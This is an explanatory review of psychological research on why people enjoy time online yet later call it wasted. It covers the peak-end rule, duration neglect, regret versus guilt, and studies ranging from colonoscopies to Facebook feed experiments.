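# Biases in retrospective judgments of whether time online was wasted

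## What does it mean to say that time online was wasted?

People often enjoy time online while it lasts and afterwards call it wasted. Research in psychology and human-computer interaction offers several explanations. Faulty memory, a belief that screen time is wasteful, or a wish to give the respectable answer may distort the later judgment. The judgment may also be right, because it reflects a loss that people don't feel while scrolling. The right explanation depends partly on what people mean by "wasted".

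In an invented but ordinary case, a student opens Instagram at ten in the evening to answer a friend's message, which takes a minute. She then watches clips, a few of them very funny, until one in the morning. If asked while she was watching, she would have said she was having a nice time. At eight, short of sleep and with an essay unwritten, she calls the evening a waste. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed the phone use of 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week. One participant described opening an app to check a friend's message and then scrolling "for a few hours".

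A recommender system is software that chooses which posts and videos each person sees, usually by predicting from past behaviour what will hold their attention. It will recommend more of what the student watched that evening if it learns from her three hours of watching, but less if it learns from her judgment at eight in the morning.

### Three questions about one evening

The vocabulary for separating these verdicts comes from Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, a paper by two psychologically minded decision theorists and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They start from instant utility: how good or bad a single moment feels, as the person reports it at that moment. Plotted over an evening, those reports make a curve, and the area under the curve is the evening's experienced utility (the paper's own name for this sum is total utility):

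U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is the feeling at time t, with zero for a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and T is the length of the episode. The paper derives the sum from three conditions: adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged, improving a moment never lowers it, and replacing one stretch with a better one always raises it. Anyone who accepts all three has to evaluate an episode by adding up the ratings of its moments, possibly after rescaling them. Order therefore makes no difference, so a good hour counts the same at the start of the evening as at the end.

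Suppose the student's feelings, on a scale from −5 to +5, average 4 in the first hour, 3 in the second and 1 in the third. If each one-point step counts the same anywhere on the scale, her evening has an experienced utility of 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

Remembered utility is her rating, given after the event, of how the evening was overall. She gives a single number, and she is unlikely to reach it by adding up three hours of feelings. The peak-end rule, the finding that such ratings follow the most intense moment and the last one, describes one way the number can differ from the sum.

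To call time online wasted is to judge that it would have been better spent otherwise. To make that judgment, the student needs to know the value of the best other thing she could have done with those three hours. Economists call this value the opportunity cost, and it isn't on her curve. If sleep and a finished essay would have been worth 12 on the same scale, an evening worth 8 was a poor use of the time, even though every hour was pleasant. "It felt good", "it was a fun evening" and "I should have gone to bed" can therefore all be true.

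It is not clear where the evening ends. Kahneman and his co-authors allow an outcome to consist of several separate stretches of time, such as a safari and the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. The student's tired morning might likewise belong to the same outcome as her evening. Five hours at −2 come to −10, which brings the total for evening and morning to −2. So when she says the next day that the evening wasn't worth it, she may be adding up her feelings accurately, but over a longer period than any question asked during the evening could have covered.

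### Regret, disappointment and guilt

Studies of phone use often ask about regret instead of waste, but the two only partly overlap. *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) describes regret as the emotion people feel when they realise or imagine that their situation would be better had they decided differently. The person must have been partly responsible for the outcome, and another decision must have seemed likely to lead to a better one. Three hours on a stalled train are wasted, but a passenger who had no other way to travel has nothing to regret. Someone can also regret posting an angry comment without thinking the hour online was wasted.

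Zeelenberg and Pieters also distinguish regret about how a person made a decision (process regret) from regret about its outcome (outcome regret). Someone who opens an app out of habit and happens on an excellent documentary may feel process regret but no outcome regret.

Disappointment with the content is a separate complaint. It arises when an outcome falls short of what the person expected, whoever caused it. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) reviews experiments in which the same poor result came either from a person's own choice or from a random procedure. Participants ascribed more regret to the person who had chosen and more disappointment to the person who had not. In a further study, people recalled an intense episode of regret or disappointment and rated the experience on nine-point scales. The urge to kick oneself averaged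 7.11 for regret and 5.16 for disappointment, while powerlessness averaged 5.84 for regret and 7.08 for disappointment. The difference matters when interpreting complaints about a feed, because better videos would cure disappointment with dull ones but might not prevent regret. The student's clips were already good, and better ones might have kept her up until two.

Guilt is harder to separate from regret. An earlier proposal was that people feel regret over harm to themselves and guilt over harm to others. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans tested this in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt* by asking 50 people to imagine leaving their shoes on a dark bathroom floor, where either they or their mother tripped over them and broke a foot. On a scale from 0 to 10, guilt rose from 5.3 for their own injury to 7.8 for their mother's. Regret barely differed (6.3 and 7.2,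 a gap that could easily be chance in a sample this small). People therefore feel regret over both kinds of harm, but guilt mainly over harming someone else.

Guilt is mainly, but not only, about harming others, since people rated their guilt at 5.3 out of 10 even when they had hurt only their own foot. Reinecke and Meier (2020), in *Guilt and media use*, trace guilt over media use to a clash with a person's own standards or with the kind of person they want to be. The student has wronged nobody by watching clips, so if she feels guilty, it is probably because she thinks she has broken a rule. Regret is also tied to self-image. In two studies with 1,998 Chinese and American participants, Zhang, Zeelenberg and colleagues found that people feel more regret over falling short of who they would like to be than of who they ought to be (*The role of self-discrepancies in distinguishing regret from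 guilt*).

Guilt is therefore weaker evidence than regret that time was badly used, since a person can break a rule about screen time and lose nothing by it. Researchers also can't treat "guilt" and "regret" as interchangeable in a survey. When only the person themselves was harmed, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans found weak correlations between ratings of regret and guilt: 0.33 in the shoe study and 0.11 in a second study about a stolen bicycle.

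### How researchers ask

The methods differ in how soon they reach a person and in how much of life a single answer has to cover.

Experience sampling collects people's reports during the day itself. Cobb and Gross, in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, distinguish a time-based form, in which a device signals at set or random times, from an event-based form, in which people report whenever a certain kind of event occurs. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, used an event-based prompt. In a sample of phone sessions, once a participant had stayed in a newly opened app for more than five seconds, the screen showed the question "why are you here" with seven possible answers, among them "communicate or interact with others" and "no specific goal". The answers record a purpose, whereas a momentary rating in the strict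 sense records a feeling. Laboratory studies can collect such ratings continuously. In a film experiment described in *Back to Bentham?*, viewers moved a sliding knob throughout each clip to show how pleasant or unpleasant it was. According to Kahneman and colleagues, several studies found that continuous reporting had little or no effect on how people later judged the whole episode.

In *The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)*, Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004) have people write a private diary of the previous day as if it were a series of scenes in a film, noting when each scene began and ended. Respondents open a second envelope and rate their feelings in each scene only after finishing the diary, so that the later questions don't shape what they write. One item is "Enjoying myself", rated from 0 ("Not at all") to 6 ("Very much"), and the list of activities includes "computer/internet/email".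 Researchers can weight the enjoyment ratings by the length of each scene to approximate experienced utility without interrupting anybody.

The studies that Cobb and Gross review disagree about how good the approximation is. One found that the two methods gave very similar profiles of feeling across the day. Another found that reconstruction gave similar averages but missed the finer changes in mood and fatigue, and a third concluded that researchers cannot safely assume the two methods give the same information. In Cobb and Gross's own comparison of 17 people, the recorded length of episodes differed between time-based sampling and reconstruction, which is a problem because the sum depends on length. Phone use is also hard to capture because the diary instructions suggest scenes of 15 minutes to two hours, while the median social media session that Ahmed and colleagues logged lasted 1.4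 minutes. Such a diary will include a three-hour evening online but miss most of forty quick checks of a phone.

Asking people at the end of a session keeps the delay short and still lets them look back. The app that Ahmed and colleagues built detected when someone left one of twelve social media and video apps, then sent a notification linking to a brief survey. One item began "Compared with what you had intended before this session started, did you spend", with answers from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more). Others covered regret and how meaningful the session had been. People answered these last two together, on the same scale and about the same few minutes, but over 1,445 sessions the answers were only weakly correlated (−0.18), which suggests that the two questions mostly measured different things.

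The regret item comes from Guo and colleagues. At eight each evening, their 17 participants reviewed screenshots of their recorded phone sessions and rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session" on a seven-point scale. The researchers waited until evening because they did not want to disrupt normal phone use, and because they thought that regret, which involves comparing what one did with what one might have done, needs time for reflection. The second reason seems right as far as it goes, since the student cannot know at one in the morning how tired she will be at eight. But waiting also gives general opinions about phones more time to influence the answer. Ahmed and colleagues found practically no correlation between delay and regret after discarding any survey that came more than an hour late, so short delays, at least, seem harmless.

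Other questions cover a whole period. Ahmed and colleagues ended each day with the statement "I feel regret about my overall phone use today". General survey questions are broader and specify no date. The questionnaire for the Day Reconstruction Method, for example, opens with "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" A survey on media habits might similarly include a question about whether people spend too much time on their phones. Respondents then have no particular evening to recall and must rely on an impression of what is typical. Kahneman and colleagues list lower susceptibility to retrospective bias among the advantages of reconstructing episodes over asking such global questions.

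### When a later judgment is biased

A retrospective judgment is biased when something irrelevant to the question influences it. The same influence can bias the answer to one question and be good evidence for another, so a test for bias has to specify the question. For example, a student might watch clips at eleven at night and be tired the next morning. If her tiredness lowers her later rating of how she felt while watching, that rating is biased. But the tiredness is relevant to whether the evening was the best use of her time, so she should consider it when judging whether the time was wasted.

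The same test applies to endings. In a sum of moments, the last ten minutes count as much as any other ten. If a flat ending lowers the student's estimate of her total enjoyment by more than those minutes contributed, their position has affected her estimate when it shouldn't have. An interviewer's disapproval is irrelevant to all three questions. Whether a newspaper article about screen time is relevant depends on what it says. She has a reason to revise her view of the evening if she learns from it that short nights lead to bad essays, but not if it only makes scrolling sound shameful.

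By this test, someone who enjoyed time online but later calls it wasted is not necessarily biased. The student's evening scored 8, but she was correct to call it wasted because a better alternative would have scored 12. To show bias, a researcher has to keep the evening the same, change something irrelevant to whether it was wasted, and see whether the judgment changes.

Researchers also need to know how respondents understood the question. In the film experiments, participants first rated how much pleasure or displeasure they had experienced "overall". Kahneman and colleagues note that someone could read this as a question about the most extreme moment, in which case basing the answer on that moment would not be a mistake. A second study therefore had participants rank the clips by how much each added to the experience of watching a whole tape. The regret item is even more open to interpretation,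 because Guo and colleagues deliberately left "regret" undefined so that people could express process regret, outcome regret or both. A score of 6 could therefore reflect any of these.

Even the sum of moments is the right standard only for some purposes. The 1997 paper restricts its analysis to situations where a separate value judgment has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion, and it states that this is not the case in every situation. If the student cared more about the essay than about a pleasant evening, she could remember the evening accurately and still call it a waste.

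## How do peaks, endings and length shape what people remember?

When people rate how a past episode felt, its length has little influence, which psychologists call duration neglect. The rating depends mostly on how the episode felt at its most intense moment and at its end, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. If both findings hold for time online, a long, mostly pleasant session that ends badly will leave a worse memory than a short, lively one, even if the long session contained far more enjoyment.

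A pair of formulas makes the contrast exact. Suppose someone rates her feelings every d minutes, n times in all. Her experienced utility is then:

U = d × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

The peak-end rule predicts her remembered utility from only two of those ratings:

R = (u_peak + u_end) / 2

Length enters the first formula through d and n. It does not enter the second at all.

In two invented sessions, a woman rates her time online every five minutes on a scale from −10 to +10. In session A, she happily watches videos for 45 minutes and rates each of the nine blocks +4. She then finds a nasty comment under one of her posts and rates the final five minutes −2. In session B, she chats with friends for 20 minutes and rates the four blocks +2, +6, +2 and +4.

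| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Experienced utility | 5 × 34 = 170 rating-minutes | 5 × 14 = 70 rating-minutes |
| Average rating | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Peak-end score | (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 | (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 |

Session A held more than twice as much total enjoyment, but by the peak-end rule she will remember session B as much better. If she ignored length but gave every block equal weight, she would remember the sessions as about equally good, because their averages are similar. B comes out well ahead only because the peak and the ending count extra. The last five minutes of session A, for example, make up a tenth of its average but half of its peak-end score.

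Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, start from the principle that adding pleasant moments to an episode should make it better and adding unpleasant ones should make it worse. They call this temporal monotonicity, and the peak-end rule violates it. If each hour of the student's evening of clips (4, 3 and 1) counts as one moment, her peak-end score is 2.5. If she had stopped at midnight, her score would have been 3.5, even though she would have missed an hour that was still mildly pleasant.

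### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

The peak-end rule began with judgments about somebody else's discomfort, though researchers have since tested it on people browsing Facebook. In an experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman recount, Varey and Kahneman showed people ratings that a stranger had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as standing in an awkward position. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort. Those extra minutes raise the total from 75 rating-minutes to 95 but lower the average of the peak and final ratings from 8 to 6. Across all the series, peak and ending together accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and length for only 3% more. But participants were reading a stranger's ratings rather than recalling their own feelings, so the experiment tests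 how people combine ratings and provides little evidence about memory.

Fredrickson and Kahneman had 32 students watch short, plotless film clips, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some horrible (a medical film of an amputation). Each clip came in two versions, one about three times as long as the other, and each student saw half the clips long and half short. The students used a sliding knob to rate their feelings during each clip, then marked a 100-millimetre line for their overall pleasure or discomfort. Lengthening the pleasant clips from an average of 37 seconds to 111 raised the overall marks only from 49.7 to 52.9, a difference that chance could easily produce. The longer unpleasant clips got worse marks than the short ones (65.3 against 55.2), but viewers' feelings also grew worse as those clips went on. Once the researchers allowed for the peak and final ratings,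 length had almost no correlation with the overall marks (0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones).

Two of the pleasant clips scored lower in the long version. Viewers gave 50.9 to 30 seconds of waves breaking on a beach and 45.2 to 100 seconds of it, although their average feelings stayed positive to the end. Only 16 people saw each version, so one clip proves little, but the knob ratings suggest that the score fell because the pleasure wore off. People may tire of a feed in the same way. Long sessions would then tend to end less pleasantly than short ones, and under the peak-end rule people would remember them less favorably as a result.

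The students guessed that the long clips had lasted about twice as long as the short ones, so they had not lost track of time. Fredrickson and Kahneman therefore attribute duration neglect to attention. In their account, people know roughly how long an episode lasted but think first of its striking moments when they evaluate it.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether such memories could lead people to choose extra pain. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree, which for most of them still hurt, but less. The researchers varied which trial came first. When told they could choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 students picked the longer one. Of the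 21 whose discomfort had clearly fallen in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. In a second experiment without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so rating does not explain the preference.

Seventeen of the original 32 correctly reported afterwards that the long trial had lasted longer. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the long trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would refuse it for another 30 seconds in slightly warmer water. This assumes that the pain itself should count, not the memory of it. The experiment rules out the idea that memory adds up pain over time, but it doesn't isolate the peak-end rule, because 30 milder seconds also lower the average pain, which could explain the preference too.

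Redelmeier and Kahneman studied this question in hospital patients, in work published in 1996. Fredrickson and Kahneman give early results for 101 patients who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Discomfort at the worst moment and in the last few minutes predicted well how patients rated the whole experience, both straight afterwards and a month later. The length of the procedure did not predict either rating.

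Such a study can't show that the ending caused the memory, since patients with painful endings may differ from others in many ways. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) addressed this problem with a randomised trial of 682 outpatients. For half of them, the doctor was to leave the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which added a period of mild discomfort. Staff learned each patient's assignment only at the final stage, so they could not treat the groups differently before then. Patients with the added ending rated their pain in the last three minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 for patients who had the ordinary procedure. Afterwards, they rated their total discomfort at 4.4, against 4.9 for the ordinary group.

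A milder ending improves the memory of a painful procedure, though only by half a point on a ten-point scale. Its effect on behaviour is less certain. Over about five years, 53% of patients given the milder ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. After the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the milder ending, but the confidence interval ran from 2% to 96%.

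### Peaks and endings, or just the average?

In the meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.581 between peak-end experience and people's later evaluations. Peak-end experience therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in those evaluations. Peaks and endings predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the overall trend did, and length had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and the ending did.

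This supports duration neglect more firmly than it supports the peak-end rule. An average, unlike a sum, doesn't grow when a pleasant session goes on longer. So if memory follows either the average or the peak-end score, a person won't rate an enjoyable evening higher for being longer. But a bad ending can lower the peak-end score much more than the average. The unpleasant last block of session A lowers the average from 4 to 3.4 and the peak-end score from 4 to 1.

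It is hard to tell whether memory follows an episode's average or its peak and ending, because the average already includes both moments. If a patient is in severe pain throughout a procedure, the average, peak and final pain will all be high, and any of them will predict a bad memory. For the unpleasant film clips, peak and final ratings had a correlation of 0.91. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average feeling during each clip and found that it added no new information. They kept the peak and the ending because two moments made a simpler summary, which is not evidence that viewers' memories ignored the rest.

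The usual remedy is to put the average into the same statistical model as the peak and the ending and see whether those two still improve the prediction. But when the predictors rise and fall together, few cases show their separate effects, and the model's estimates become unstable. A better remedy is to design episodes in which the predictors don't move together. *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018) partly did this with 401 people who had to keep adding numbers on a screen. The hardest stretch always came in the middle, which helped to separate the peak from the ending. Even so, remembered discomfort correlated at 0.86 with the average, 0.84 with the peak and 0.76 with the ending. In the statistical model, the peak and ending accounted for most of the predictive power, and the average and first ratings together added a little.

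The colonoscopy trial also doesn't settle whether memory follows the peak and end or the average. Across patients, average pain had a correlation of 0.56 with remembered discomfort, against 0.44 for the peak and 0.33 for the final minutes, each taken alone. The comparison between the two groups slightly favors the peak-end formula. Their peaks were almost equal, so the formula predicts a gap of about 0.45 points in memory, while their average pain differed by only 0.2. The observed gap was 0.5, but patients' answers varied so widely that its margin of error runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, which includes both predictions.

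The evidence on length is much cleaner. Hsu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do between five and nine blocks of the task, and length had a correlation of −0.03 with remembered discomfort. But people in these studies had little reason to find an episode surprisingly long. Kahneman and colleagues expect length to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expected. Opening an app to answer one message and leaving three hours later would be an example.

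The wording of the question may matter too. "How was it?" draws attention to feelings, whereas "Was it a waste of time?" draws attention to time, and Fredrickson and Kahneman suppose that people would stop neglecting duration if something made them think about it. If so, people judging whether time was wasted could treat length in two different ways. The student would count all three hours as time spent, because the question is about time, but would judge the pleasure by its average or by its peak and ending, which do not grow with the hours. Longer sessions would therefore seem more wasteful. That would be a bias, since the extra hours of pleasure are as relevant to the judgment as the extra time spent, but none of these experiments tested for it.

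### From single episodes to days and months

Film clips and medical procedures have a clear beginning and end, but much time online is scattered over the day, and surveys often ask about it as a whole. Neubauer, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *How was your day?*, compared how people said they felt during the day with how they recalled feeling that evening. They asked 242 people in New York how they felt five times a day for two weeks, and each evening asked how they had felt that day. A second study did the same with 175 people over up to three separate weeks.

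The evening reports were mostly fair summaries of the day. In the first study, their correlations with the day's average were about 0.6, so people could generally tell their good days from their bad ones. Peaks and endings added little. In the second study, adding the peak and the last rating to the average explained 2 percentage points more of the variation in evening reports of negative feelings, and 0.05 points more for positive feelings. Five prompts a day will often miss the real peak, which may hide some of its influence.

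Over a month, the answer depends on how the question is worded. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) collected 131,575 momentary reports from 1,889 people in Germany and Poland over four weeks, then asked them to look back. Everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". Some also rated "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy", and others estimated their average response to the momentary question.

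In the model for the general statement, the month's average had a weight of 0.52, the single best moment 0.13 and the last moment 0.14. For the statement about the past four weeks, the last moment still had some influence (0.10), but the best moment had no detectable effect. When people estimated their average response, neither moment had a detectable effect. The best day and the best week still influenced those estimates, but a person's best week supplies about a quarter of the reports in the month's average, so the effects of the best week and the average are hard to separate (their correlation was 0.89).

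Scharbert and colleagues suggest that people tend to answer a familiar, general question quickly, using whatever comes to mind, while a reminder of particular occasions helps them to average those occasions. They had not predicted the pattern, so they offer this as an explanation to test. They also point out that relying on peaks and endings may be reasonable. The statement "In general, I feel happy" does not refer specifically to the past four weeks, and someone whose life has recently improved has good reason to give recent weeks more weight.

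If the pattern carries over to time online, one memorable or recent evening will influence a statement such as "I generally enjoy social media" more than it influences answers about particular sessions. But the pattern may not carry over neatly, because when Scharbert and colleagues ran the same tests on anxiety, stress and energy, peaks and endings had different effects for each.

### Rosier, or only stronger?

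Scharbert and colleagues conclude that people exaggerate both good and bad feelings when they look back. In the month-long study, people remembered more happiness than they had reported at the time, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). They also remembered more anxiety and stress, and those gaps were larger, between about half a standard deviation and more than one.

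Neubauer and colleagues found that in the evening, people in the first study remembered their negative feelings as about 3 points stronger, on a 100-point scale, than the day's average, with no reliable difference for positive feelings. The gap for negative feelings was 4.3 points among people aged 25 to 40 and 1.6 among those aged 53 to 65. In the second study, only people over 65 remembered their positive feelings as stronger than they had been. Studies of phone use rely heavily on students, who are closer in age to the group that most overestimated its negative feelings.

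Meals may be a better comparison with time online than colonoscopies, because they are frequent, ordinary and usually pleasant. Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2021), in *Memorable meals*, had 103 people, nearly all of them students, record everything they ate for eight days and rate how much they enjoyed it. The average rating was 80.4 out of 100, but right after the eight days, participants remembered their enjoyment as 75.4. Their worst meals predicted how much enjoyment they remembered, but their best and last meals did not.

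The researchers had expected people to remember their meals as more enjoyable than they were, but the opposite happened. The result for best meals is weaker than it looks because nearly everyone had at least one meal close to the top of the scale, so the best meals differed too little between people to predict anything. The result for worst meals shows a gap in the peak-end rule, which does not specify whether the peak is a good or a bad moment when an episode has both. Session A, for example, scores 1 if its peak is the +4 and −2 if its peak is the nasty comment at the end.

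### What changes with delay

Memories of feeling also change as time passes. Fredrickson and Kahneman found signs of this within an hour. Of the 96 students who ranked the clips in their second study, half knew about the task in advance and could form their opinions while watching, and the other half had to rank the clips from memory. For unpleasant clips, the small correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 in the first group and 0.12 in the second, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

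The pleasant clips changed places when students ranked them from memory. These students put the puppy playing with a flower higher than the other group did, and the waves lower. Fredrickson and Kahneman suspect that they were judging the idea of each film rather than recalling how they had felt, and a puppy sounds more appealing than a beach even if the beach was nicer to watch.

The peak-end rule may stop working over longer delays. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2013) report in *Hedonic Evaluation over Short and Long Retention Intervals* that peaks and endings shaped people's evaluations after a short delay, when people were still drawing on memories of particular events, but not after a long one. Scharbert and colleagues warn, however, that this work did not control for how good the experience was on average, which may partly explain the peak-end effect after the short delay.

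Other results fit less well with the idea that the peak-end effect fades over time. The colonoscopy patients' ratings a month later still followed the worst and last moments. In the study of meals, the worst meal predicted remembered enjoyment almost as strongly after four weeks as it had at first, even though average remembered enjoyment had risen back to 79.3, close to what people had originally reported. A painful procedure or a terrible dinner may stay in mind longer than the high point of a pleasant week.

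Villinger and colleagues describe a theory that would explain why delay matters. As people forget the details of an event, they rely more on their general knowledge and beliefs about similar events. If the student rates her evening the next morning, a flat last half-hour may lower her rating. If she rates it two months later, she may have forgotten both that half-hour and the funny clips, and would then have to base her rating on what she thinks an evening on Instagram is usually like.

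## Is time online remembered as better or worse than it felt?

People who rate a browsing session both post by post and as a whole rate the whole about as pleasant as the individual posts, or slightly more pleasant. This makes it hard to attribute complaints about wasted time to people misremembering how much they enjoyed it. But only a few small experiments make this comparison. Most studies of phones and video compare people's memories with something else, such as their other sessions, or do not measure how the time felt.

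### Twelve minutes on Facebook

In the closest test, *Emotional Utility and Recall of the Facebook News Feed*, Nontasil and Payne (2019) had 53 students and staff of the University of Bath browse their own Facebook feeds in a laboratory, one at a time. Each browsed for at least 10 minutes, then stopped when they chose within the next five. They could read, "like", share and open links, but not post or comment, and software recorded the screen. Nobody told them in advance what questions would follow.

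After a questionnaire that took five to seven minutes, participants rated the whole session on a scale from −10 (negative) to +10 (positive). They then wrote down every post they could remember. Finally, they looked through the recording, added the posts they had forgotten and rated each post on the same scale. On average they had seen 28 posts in just under 12 minutes. Their ratings averaged 2.79 for the individual posts but 3.62 for the session as a whole.

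Nontasil (2021), in *Emotional Responses to the Facebook News Feed*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, attributes the difference to the peak-end rule. The most intense post in each session averaged 7.66, so a memory that leans on that post will come out above the average. The equation that best fitted the answers was:

session rating = 1.11 + 0.30 × peak + 0.05 × end

Each additional point in the rating of the most intense post was associated with a session rating 0.30 points higher. For the last post, the difference was only 0.05 points, which could easily be due to chance. Together, the two post ratings explained 20% of the variation in session ratings, compared with 10% for the average rating of all posts. Remembered experience was therefore related to the peak, but had no detectable relationship to the end. The relationship to the peak was also weaker than under the simple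 formula, a plain average of peak and end, which would have put the session rating at about 5.4.

The evidence for a gap between 2.79 and 3.62 is weak. The thesis reports the gap as significant at the 5% level (t = 1.92, with 52 degrees of freedom), but only on a one-sided test, which disregards the possibility that people remember the experience as worse than it felt. A two-sided test needs a t of about 2.01. A one-sided test is defensible, because Nontasil set out to test whether memory is biased towards the positive.

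The post ratings may also misstate how browsing felt. Participants gave them last, while looking at a recording, so the experiment compares two retrospective judgments. A joke is rarely as funny the second time, and that alone could have made the post ratings lower than the original feelings. Nontasil accepted this risk because rating posts during browsing might have changed what people remembered.

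The average also gives every post the same weight, however long someone looked at it, whereas experienced utility weights feelings by how long they last. If people lingered over posts they liked and scrolled quickly past dull ones, the average would understate how good their time felt, and weighting by time could shrink or eliminate the gap.

### Leaving on a bad post

If people remember Facebook as better than it felt, and their memory depends heavily on how a session ended, they could remember it more accurately by leaving right after a post they dislike. Nontasil tested this idea with 26 pairs of people. One member of each pair browsed for at least five minutes and then stopped at the first post that produced a negative feeling. The partner stopped after the same number of minutes, whatever was on the screen. This time, everyone rated each post immediately after reading it.

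The instruction changed the endings as planned. The last post averaged −2.53 for people who left on a bad one and 1.53 for their partners. Given the peaks each group reported, the simple peak-end formula predicts session ratings of about 1.5 for the people who left on a bad post and 3.1 for their partners. The actual ratings were 2.88 and 2.73, so the people with the worse ending did not remember the session as less pleasant.

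Nontasil suspects that the live ratings removed the effect. After each post, participants had to type a phrase describing it and choose a number. They read only 13 posts in about the time that people in the first experiment read 28. These interruptions may have made them more aware of each reaction and encouraged them to rate the session by averaging the numbers they had just entered. In the group that left on a bad post, session ratings did follow the average closely (a correlation of 0.76). But their partners also rated each post, and for them the average predicted the session rating no better than the peak did (0.45 for both).

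A later experiment in the thesis also counts against the explanation that live rating caused the averaging. Seventy people browsed without interruption and rated the posts afterwards from a recording. The average post rating still correlated more strongly with the session rating (0.53) than the peak did (0.39), and the rating of the last post had no reliable correlation with it.

A simpler explanation is that the ending hardly mattered. From the two groups' peaks and endings, the equation from the first experiment predicts session ratings of 2.65 and 2.59, a difference too small for an experiment with 26 pairs to detect. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether live rating changes memory, but it is consistent with the earlier sign that the last post has almost no effect on the session rating.

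Endings may still matter elsewhere online. A post that someone mildly dislikes is a less unpleasant ending than an insult under their own photo. The participants also knew that a bad post was their signal to stop, so they may have discounted it.

### Why a rosier memory does not explain the complaint

In all three experiments, people rated the session higher than the average rating of its posts. The difference was 0.83 points in the first experiment, about half a point in each group of the second, and 0.26 points in the third, which had 70 people. The pooled difference, based on the figures in the thesis, is about half a point on a 21-point scale, with a margin of error from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

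Memory may match experience even more closely on an ordinary website. Noponen (2019), in *Are memories consistent with experience?*, had people rate their experience of a website while they did tasks on it, immediately afterwards and a week later. The later ratings mostly agreed with the earlier ones. The most intense and final moments were strongly related to what people remembered, though less so after a week. A site that people visit to get something done probably offers fewer highs than a social feed, so people would have less to exaggerate when they look back.

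A small bias toward remembering browsing as better than it felt does not explain why people call it a waste. The most intense post in a mostly pleasant feed is usually a good one, so a memory that gives extra weight to the peak should make the session seem better in retrospect. Nontasil and Payne suggest that this bias may make the feed more attractive the next time someone thinks of opening it.

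The peak-end rule can still make a session look worse, as when a nasty comment spoils the last five minutes. But this could explain a common complaint only if such sessions were common, and only four of the 53 people in the first Facebook experiment rated their session as negative overall. Participants didn't leave because the pleasure had run out, since they rated their last post 3.23 on average, slightly above the rest. The film of waves on a beach lost its appeal within 100 seconds, but these feeds stayed appealing for 12 minutes. The experiment doesn't show whether a feed can stay appealing for three hours, which is how long the student watched clips.

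### Phones, messages and absorption

Over longer periods, too, people remember their use as more rewarding than they reported at the time. In *Reporting Mobile Social Media Use*, Naab, Karnowski and Schlütz (2019) surveyed 112 German students about their usual use of YouTube, WhatsApp and Facebook. They then texted the students three times a day for two weeks, each time with a link to questions about their most recent session. The students' agreement that they used WhatsApp to be close to others averaged 4.38 on a five-point scale in the survey, but 2.77 in the reports on single sessions. Most of the other rewards showed the same pattern, and the researchers describe the memory of use as "somewhat gilded".

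The survey came before the two weeks of reports, so the two don't cover the same sessions. Naab and colleagues chose that order because two weeks of self-observation seemed to teach people about their own habits. Students who had already taken part in a pilot study gave survey answers that agreed better with their reports. The two questions also differ in meaning. A student can truthfully say that she uses WhatsApp to be close to people even if most of her messages are about who is buying milk. Her average over single sessions will then be lower than her general answer, even if her memory is accurate. The researchers also sent no prompts after ten at night, when the student in the example opened Instagram.

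In some ways, the survey made students' time online look worse than their reports at the time did. Students recalled their YouTube sessions as about ten minutes longer than they had first reported, or nearly twice as long. In the survey, they also described their use of all three services as more automatic and said they paid less attention to Facebook. The same general impression can therefore exaggerate both what people get from a service and how much time they spend on it without thinking.

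A different check is to compare how people expect to feel after using their phones with how people report feeling afterwards. In *Expectations and experiences of screen time, social interaction, and solitude*, Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2023) asked 314 people to imagine spending seven minutes on their phones however they liked. On average, they expected their positive feelings afterwards to be 33 out of 100. A separate group of 210 students who did this reported an average of 42. The gap is poor evidence of a prejudice against phones in particular, because talking to a stranger beat expectations by about as much (52 expected, 61 reported), and because the forecasts and reports came from different people.

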